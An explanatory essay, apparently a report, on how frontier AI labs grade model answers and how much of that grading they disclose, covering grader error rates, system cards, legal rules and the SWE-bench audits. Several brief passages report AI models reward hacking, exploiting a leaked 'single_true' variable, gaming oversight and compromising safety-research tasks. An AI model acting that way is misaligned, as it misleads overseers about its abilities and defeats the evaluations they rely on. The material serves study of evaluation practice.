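# Should frontier AI labs publish how they verify model answers?

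## What answer verification is and what publishing it would involve

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a lab releases a model, it also publishes the model's scores on tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure that people use to compare models. A score depends on both the model and how a person or program decided which answers were right. A lab's answer-verification procedure is everything it does to make that decision, including its checks on the person or program that marks the answers.

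Labs publish only part of these procedures. People who want more disclosure argue that it would let outsiders find errors in marking and reproduce results. People who want less reply that a published test is easier to cheat on, and that public questions end up in training data. Both sides may be right about different parts of the procedure.

### One question, from prompt to score

A lab might ask a model how long a pump that moves 5 litres a minute takes to fill a 900-litre tank. It asks through a harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness supplies the prompt and any tools or memory, and sets the limits on retries. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with "180 minutes". The harness saves a transcript, the full record of what the model did on the task.

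The grader then marks the answer. A grader can be a person, a program or another model. Here it is a short program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with the answer key, the reference answer written by the question's author, which is "3 hours". Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for software developers, includes example code for a similar rule. The code trims stray spaces, ignores capitalization, checks whether the output equals the key, and divides the number of matches by the number of questions.

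The pump answer is wrong under that rule because the two strings differ. Marking a right answer wrong is called a false rejection, and the opposite error is a false acceptance. Suppose a grader passes 150 of the 200 answers on a test, so the lab reports a score of 75%. If ten of the rejected answers were right and failed only because of their wording, the true score is 80%, but readers can't tell this from the reported score.

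The arithmetic is worth writing out. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model truly answers correctly, $r$ the rate at which the grader rejects right answers, and $w$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

$$\text{reported score} = a(1-r) + (1-a)w.$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, use the same model. It follows that a true gap between two models shrinks by the factor $1-r-w$. For a set of 500 mathematics problems they cite a rule-based grader with $r$ = 10.4% and $w$ = 0, and a language model used as a grader with $r$ = 16.2% and $w$ = 33.6%. Two models that truly solve 80% and 50% of the problems would score about 72% and 45% with the first grader, and about 74% and 59% with the second. The stronger model's score hardly moves, while a gap of thirty points becomes one of fifteen. (All this assumes that the grader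 errs equally often on both models, which it may not.)

A careful lab also checks the grader. In *Beyond Scalars* (2026), a program marked the answers first, a language model took the unclear cases, and people then reviewed 100 of that model's verdicts and agreed with over 95% of them. A check that takes less work is to look for results that cannot be true. The experiment in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) at first gave a very small model 100% on a trivia test. The code that read the grader's verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as right.

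These repairs can change a score substantially. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After fixes and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

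### Five kinds of grader

The pump program is an exact-match grader, or a rule-based one if it also knows some equivalences, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Its usual mistake is false rejection. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based graders for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. One of the paper's examples of a missed match is "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) records a case where a grader rejected "f(x)=2x" because the answer key had a space before the x. Huang and colleagues also found that false rejections became more common as the models under test became stronger, so a lab's best model may lose the most marks under an exact-match grader.

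For programming tasks, the grader is usually test code, which runs the model's program and checks the result. False acceptance is the typical error, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. If a sorting function is tested only on 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a faulty repair to a text-escaping function that passed every test because none covered the downstream code for web addresses. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 19 to 29% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests. Test code can also reject good work. Anthropic mentions tasks that asked for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests checked one particular location.

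A model grader is a language model that marks answers by following a written prompt. It suits questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which string matching fails because the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". The grader's prompt can be very short. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it contains the question, the response, the reference answer, and an instruction to reply with 1 for accurate or 0 for inaccurate and no explanation.

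Model graders tend to err towards acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60 to 65% of the errors made by the three best small graders came from accepting wrong answers. But Gupta and Joshi cite one grader that accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. By one estimate in their survey, a panel of nine frontier models is worth only about two independent votes, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

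Experts often grade open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. For example, a rubric for explaining to a patient why antibiotics will not cure a cold might give two points for saying that viruses cause colds and one for mentioning resistance. An answer that covers both but adds dangerous advice would still get full marks, unless the rubric's author foresaw that advice. A sound explanation that uses different reasoning would lose points.

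Experts also cannot always decide whether an answer is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports a manual review of 77 suspicious software repairs. The reviewers judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which is a demanding standard for open-ended work. Since experts are also slow and expensive, labs have good reason to have a model grade answers against the rubric and use experts to check the model's grading.

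The fifth kind is the formal proof checker. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows. False acceptances mostly come from errors in translating the problem into Lean. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can produce a different theorem, and the checker will accept a proof of that theorem instead. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic tests on five Lean benchmarks and their variants and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checked evidence of a defect. Some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, and others were false as written, so they could not be proved at all.

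Checkers can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are good at finding them. After two rounds of bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more checkers so that users can run one proof through several.

### Three uses of the same machinery

Labs use graders during training as well as to score finished models before release. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same graders can be used for both purposes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, used one set of exact-match rules, model graders and test code both to compute rewards and to measure the results.

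A grading error in a final test misstates what the model can do, while one in training changes what the model learns. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it.

A better training grader can also make a better model. When Huang and colleagues had a model grader recheck the answers their rule-based grader had rejected, the average score of the model they were training rose from 55.0 to 57.3 across six mathematics benchmarks, and training took about a quarter longer. A grader used in training is therefore a commercial asset, and a competitor who obtained it would save the work of building one. Even *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), an early proposal for disclosure, asked companies to document their models but not to reveal "proprietary training techniques".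 But a lab that uses the same grader for scoring and training cannot publish the scoring grader and keep the training grader to itself.

The third use is to check a single claimed result for which no answer key exists. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a running table of the checks, with logs. Secrecy would have served no purpose here, since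 nobody needed to keep the question unseen in order to test the next model on it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed that any paper with Lean code had been verified would have been wrong in those cases. Outsiders could discover this only because the code was public.

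### Four layers of disclosure

A lab that decides to publish its procedure has four different things it could release.

| Layer | What it contains | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| The method in words | The kind of grader, how marks become a score, how the lab checked the grader | "We match final answers against a reference answer" |
| The grader itself | Code, rubric, or the model grader's prompt and version | The short matching program |
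| Questions and answer keys | The tasks and their reference answers | The question about the tank, and "3 hours" |
| Transcripts | The record of each attempt, with its mark | The working, "180 minutes", marked wrong |

A description in words doesn't fully specify how a grader behaves. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewordings, although a lab could fairly describe all four as matching answers against a key. Someone with the matching program could predict that it will mishandle units, but would also need the key and the transcript to see that it did so on the pump question.

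Anyone who has the transcripts can also regrade the answers without rerunning the model. In the trivia experiment of *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, generating the transcripts took hours of computing, while regrading them took minutes and cost almost nothing. Transcripts can reveal errors in the answer key too. During work on *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), the developers noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers.

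The layers sometimes overlap. In a programming benchmark, the test code serves as both the grader and the answer key. A transcript normally contains the question, so a lab that wants to keep its questions secret also has to withhold or edit its transcripts. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) groups the questions, keys, matching rule and scoring formula as "content", and separates them from "design", meaning what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. Here the matching rule needs its own category, because a lab can publish it without revealing any questions.

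Labs usually make such disclosures in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards, but these cards describe only part of the verification procedure. The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2018 as a one- or two-page record that would include details of the evaluation procedure. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to whole systems at Meta. OpenAI published system cards for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed, according to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*.

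Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which introduced a first card for the ranking of Instagram posts, left open which parts of a system to discuss, when, and with whom. Labs face the same choices when they publish how they grade answers. A lab could describe its method to everyone on release day, show the grader to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the questions two years later, once it has retired the test. Any recommendation on whether labs should publish how they verify answers therefore has to specify which layer to publish, to whom, and when, because a yes or no is too coarse.

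## What labs publish about their grading now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, covers dozens of tests. The detail about grading varies so much that a reader can recompute the final score for some tests with a calculator but can't tell whether a person or a model marked the answers for others.

### Inside one system card

HealthBench is a public benchmark of health questions on which answers earn points from a rubric. A long answer has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians' questions, every further 500 characters cost 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. Astra's unadjusted score was 68.2 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjusted score is

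$$68.2 - 1.47 \times \frac{3185-2000}{500} \approx 64.7,$$

which is the figure that OpenAI reports.

The adjustment can change which model comes first. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points, the older GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest unadjusted score, at 58.7 against Astra's 56.9. After the adjustment, Astra led 58.3 to 57.0. Readers can undo the penalty because OpenAI published the formula and both sets of scores. The scores that go into the formula are harder to check because OpenAI does not name the grader that applied the rubric. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct a "misconfiguration", but it did not describe the mistake or include the old scores in its note.

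OpenAI describes its grading rules for tests of hacking ability in detail. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress. A model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs code of its choice in any of five attempts. OpenAI says it has slightly changed the scoring and its test infrastructure since the previous card, and that the changes raised scores a little.

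SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark about finding such flaws, has a public grader that runs the model's demonstration of a flaw on vulnerable, repaired and up-to-date versions of the software. OpenAI used this grader for its previous card, then found that the grader could not reliably determine whether the demonstration depended on the right source files. For Astra, a second AI agent reads the transcript and checks whether repairing those files makes the demonstration fail. OpenAI sent the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. OpenAI could find the fault because the grader was public, but it describes the replacement in one sentence and does not name the underlying model.

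The least detailed descriptions of grading are for short written answers about biology, which take a good deal of judgement to grade. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and TroubleshootingBench has 156 similar questions about unpublished procedures. OpenAI explains where the questions came from and how PhD scientists did on them, but not who or what graded the answers on either test. It uses the scientists' 80th percentile as a warning threshold, which is 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra scored 41.36% and 48.44%, respectively.

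That omission could matter. Suppose the ProtocolQA grader never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 23% of the right ones. By the formula in the previous section, Astra's true score would be 41.36 / 0.77, or about 54%, which is level with the threshold if OpenAI marked the scientists' own answers correctly. Such an error rate is plausible, since Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a grader that rejected right answers much more often. Here it would have made little difference, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on the three other tests of this kind and OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards anyway.

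OpenAI is more open about how it grades refusals. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, which is below the 80% threshold. Safety training makes the model decline some of these questions, so OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a success. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of the count, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%. Whether Astra passes the threshold depends on how refusals are counted, and readers can compare the rules because OpenAI published both of its scores.

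OpenAI describes a model grader most specifically in a test for what it calls oversight gaming. A model does this when it reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older OpenAI model, reads Astra's reasoning and flags such cases. OpenAI publishes part of the background information it gave this grader and some of the snippets the grader flagged.

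The table compares OpenAI's descriptions of four of these tests.

| Test | Grader | Rubric, prompt or rule | Questions | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Not named | Public rubric, with the length formula | Public | None |
| SEC-bench Pro | An unnamed AI agent | A one-sentence description | Public | None |
| TroubleshootingBench | Not named | Not given | Described, with no example | None |
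| Oversight gaming | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Part of the prompt | Described | Short snippets |

None of OpenAI's four descriptions includes a rate of agreement between the grader and human experts, though OpenAI did check some verdicts by hand. In a related set of tests, a monitoring model read Astra's reasoning and judged whether Astra had acted without the user's consent. OpenAI compared those judgements with a grader's labels, and its staff reviewed the disagreements. They concluded that most came from imperfections in the test, such as the monitor and the grader differing over which file operation needed consent. OpenAI gives no error rate for the grader, so readers cannot tell how accurate the labels are.

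Labs publish transcripts less often than any other part of their grading, although OpenAI's experience shows their value. One of its biology tests asked models to pick out the protein designs that bind to a target. Each set of five designs contained exactly one that did, which the models were not supposed to know. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". An outsider with only the score and the test's description could not have found this flaw. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because of it.

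### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's cards have a reputation for detail. *GPT-5.6*, a review of the card for OpenAI's previous model, calls that card "a light read" that lacks many things Anthropic's cards include. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* credited Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus card with a "high level of detail" on biological and chemical risks. It listed more than ten evaluations of those risks, with results for both people and AI models for comparison. It rated Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate" and found nothing on those risks for DeepSeek's R1. These judgements concern how much a lab reports overall, and a card can be long without identifying its graders.

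Anthropic also keeps a public record of its corrections. The first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of the model's scores on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic also wrote that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions. It then corrected the card to state that the training data had come from a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test questions, and replaced the chart with one showing results on a "semi-private" set that it had not trained on. Without the correction, readers would have taken the old chart as evidence of performance on unfamiliar puzzles.

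Anthropic made smaller changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, 2026. Two days later, it corrected figures that named the wrong model and changed the effort setting reported for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high". An outsider who tried to repeat that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two hacking benchmarks that OpenAI also uses. To compare the two companies' scores, a reader needs to know the scoring rule and grader version as well as the benchmark's name, because OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring between two consecutive cards.

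Google DeepMind spreads its material over several documents. Its *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. Gemini 3 Pro also had a methodology supplement, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, so a reader who wants to know how Google graded one test may have to check all three. The model's safety report, *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, explains how Google chose which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers to consider. The company used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and describes the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain. This helps explain what the tests are for, but not how Google graded the answers.

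It is also harder to see what Google has changed in its model cards. OpenAI and Anthropic list changes at the front of their cards. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives the date each card was last updated, such as October 13, 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon, but does not list the changes.

### A checklist for graders

How detailed a report seems depends on what the reviewer looks for. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a fixed list of 28 criteria for what a lab should report about a benchmark on chemical or biological risks. They developed the list with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Several of the criteria concern grading.

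For every benchmark, a lab should state the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how it created the grading criteria and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, the lab should say who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, the lab should name the underlying model and any changes to it, describe the grading process, and say whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of people or other model graders. If something is too dangerous to publish, the lab can show it to an independent party and publish that party's statement.

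STREAM assesses reporting, not the quality of the test. A lab that reports 70% agreement between its grader and experts can therefore satisfy the criterion on agreement as well as one that reports 95%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the list to three reports from spring 2025 that predate STREAM. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment.

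OpenAI's report wholly or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on the open-ended ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Google's met at most 5 of 19 on any test, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. But more than two thirds of the criteria were each wholly or partly met by at least one of the three reports, so most of the missing information was of a kind that a competitor had already published without apparent harm. For example, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave.

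Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, one of which was to include an example question. For Opus 4, Anthropic used 33 private questions on bioweapons, and readers could not tell whether these tested factual recall or planning, or whether a correct answer meant a summary or a precise technical detail. Reed and colleagues point out that a lab could publish one example, redacted if necessary, and still keep many of the benefits of a private test.

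One of their cases shows how a marking rule can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions that required choosing a single correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the questions, later tested both models under a stricter rule that gives credit only for finding all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology problems.

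OpenAI has since adopted the stricter rule. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it explains that a response earns credit only if it contains every correct statement and no incorrect one, and it reports how 36 virologists scored. But its descriptions of ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench still omit the information STREAM asks for about graders, including their identity and their agreement with other graders.

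### Wider audits

Reed and colleagues read three reports closely, while *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The paper's software combines records of test runs with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags what is missing. It also traces each score to the specific measurement behind it. For example, a headline such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on one subset of a 500-question version of the benchmark, as reported by one testing firm.

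Researchers found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings an outsider would need to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in the researchers' scheme.

The reproducibility fields mostly cover how the model produced its answers: the prompt template, the length limit, the amount of reasoning, and the temperature, which controls randomness. A developer could publish all of these without identifying the grader. The software also relies on what contributors and converters have entered into a shared database, so some of the zeros may be for settings that a developer published elsewhere.

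The study also found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in grading, the harness or the settings may explain some of the disagreements, but the records are usually too sparse to tell which.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research centre Simula, summarizes a study by Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety. The study compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary evaluation methods. Others need a very large computing budget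 or model settings that the company does not offer to customers.

Publishing the grader would remove only part of that obstacle. An outsider with the right grader but without the computing budget still could not repeat the test, though with the transcripts they could regrade it. The centre also found that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors' models. It considers poor reproducibility a problem of the whole industry. (Michael Riegler, who led this study, is also one of the many authors of *Evaluation Cards*, so the two audits are not entirely independent.)

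### What the labs ask of others

Labs have also written advice for outside evaluators, so readers can compare the labs' practice with their own standards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports and describe its tasks. It also asks them to report which model, tools, harness and safeguards they tested, how much computing they allowed, and how they looked for problems that distort scores, including contamination, refusals and unfairly scored tasks.

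The playbook gives an example of such checks. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. People then reviewed the successes and found that the model had achieved some by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants evaluators to show which successes they disqualified and why.

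OpenAI follows much of this advice in the Astra card. It gives ExploitGym results for different amounts of computing and reports scores with and without an adjustment for refusals. It also warns that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI dropped an older test of research skills after a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

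OpenAI's playbook hardly covers graders, so the unnamed graders in the biology section do not contradict it. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to report their scoring method when they compare several models, but not to name a model grader, publish its prompt, or report how often it agrees with experts. The year before, STREAM had asked for at least a description of the grader and a statement on any comparison with experts. OpenAI mostly reports what it recommends that others report, so the weakness lies in its recommendations.

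Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is narrower. It accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail and why that matters, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers as failures. Anthropic's description of its 33 bioweapons questions in 2025 would not have met the first request. A precise definition of a pass is riskier to publish for bioweapons than for wellbeing, but the company could have shown how it defined a pass on one harmless example.

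### What the law requires

Three legal instruments apply to the tests that frontier labs run for severe risks, and they differ in whether they cover the grader. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires the most. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe how the company scored its evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These requirements leave open whether a company must name a model grader or compare it with experts. Companies need to publish at most a summary.

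California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, before or when it releases a new frontier model. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The law does not mention graders, and a developer can summarize an assessment without describing how it graded the answers.

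The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Those records would have had to cover the grader, since replication is impossible without it, but developers would not have had to publish them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

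These rules don't cover most of the scores in a release announcement. They apply to a lab's results in mathematics or ordinary programming only if the lab relies on those results to assess a severe risk. Otherwise, the lab can choose whether to disclose how it graded them.

### Does criticism punish candour?

Because disclosure is voluntary, some people worry that criticism could lead labs to disclose less. Critics can quote a lab that admits a flaw in its tests, but they have little to work with when a card is short and vague. If detailed cards get most of the harsh reviews, labs may start writing shorter ones.

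The Norwegian study shows how this can happen. Its sharpest criticism of Anthropic is that it understated the ways Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models. For example, the model was about seven times more likely than its predecessors to compromise AI safety research tasks. Simula calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. But the number came from test results from the UK's AI safety institute that Anthropic had published in its own card. If Anthropic had left the number out, Simula could not have made that criticism from the card.

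There is also some evidence that labs are disclosing less. The same study found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data that it had given in earlier cards. More broadly, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular scoring of AI developers led by Stanford researchers, gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and only about 40 in December 2025. The index changed its questions and its set of companies in between, so the drop overstates any change in behaviour. Neither finding shows that criticism was the cause, since competition, fear of lawsuits or a lack of time before release would have the same effect.

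Labs can also draw criticism for not publishing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of promises to governments. A spokesperson had said on April 2 that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still none. Google later published one, and in November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) stated that it included more essential information than previous cards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were right, though it is only one case.

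Reviewers also reward detail. The Future of Life Institute and the Norwegian centre both gave Anthropic credit for it, the latter in the same study that criticized the company. Criticism hasn't stopped labs from publishing unflattering results either. OpenAI reported near the top of the Astra card that it is now harder for other models to detect misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning.

The claim that criticism leads labs to disclose less has weak support in general, but it is more convincing for individual details. A lab is unlikely to stop publishing cards, because people would notice. But few readers would notice if it dropped one detail about contamination or never measured how often its grader agrees with experts. Critics can counter this by checking every card against the same list, as Reed and colleagues did, and faulting labs for omitting the agreement rate but not for reporting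 a disappointing one.

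## Errors found in published graders: the SWE-bench audits

A critic can see that a lab has left out its grader's error rate, but finding the errors requires access to the grader. Outsiders have that access for SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks whose reference solutions and test code are public, along with the tasks themselves and thousands of graded answers. Researchers inside and outside the labs have used this material to find a large number of marking errors. But openness also had a drawback, because every company that trains models on public code had access to the same answers.

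### How hidden tests mark a code fix

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each task is based on a fault report, called an issue, and the pull request that resolved it, which contains the repair and some new tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and it writes a patch, a set of edits to that code.

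The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the original repair, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the repair, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

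The programmer wrote the new tests to confirm one particular repair, often after a discussion that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with their exact wording. A model that reads only the user's report could reasonably make the setting work instead, and it would fail the test.

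OpenAI tried to remove such tasks with the help of 93 Python developers. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and dropped every task with a 2 or a 3, or with another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI chose 500, including as many of the hardest as it could, and released them on August 13, 2024, as SWE-bench Verified. It also published the developers' ratings and the rubric they used. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one.

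### What OpenAI found eighteen months later

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best reported score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue the engineers flagged.

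The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour not specified in the task description. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user pointed out that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are labels that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. A model can solve this in many ways, but the test file imports `get_annotation`, a new function that the original programmer happened to write as part of the solution. The issue gives no hint of that name. If a patch has no function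 called `get_annotation`, the import fails and the grader marks the patch wrong without checking any diagrams.

In one example of wide tests, from the symbolic mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

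These figures imply a limit on honest scores:

$$0.594 \times 138 \approx 82, \qquad \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%, \qquad 100\% - 16.4\% = 83.6\%.$$

A model that solved every fair task and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best model in February scored 80.9%. If it passed only fair tasks, it was about 14 tasks short of that limit, and much of the competition between labs at the top of the table was over a handful of tasks.

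The calculation assumes that the engineers judged correctly and that no model can pass a flawed task without having seen the answers. But OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions. That would raise the limit. The calculation also treats the 362 tasks outside the audit as fair. A model can pass them, since o3 did so consistently, but o3 may have seen the answers. If some of these tasks are unfair too, the limit is lower.

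Two months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model scored 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, well above the limit of 418. If OpenAI's count is right, the model passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged the tasks too severely.

### Why memory helps with an unfair test

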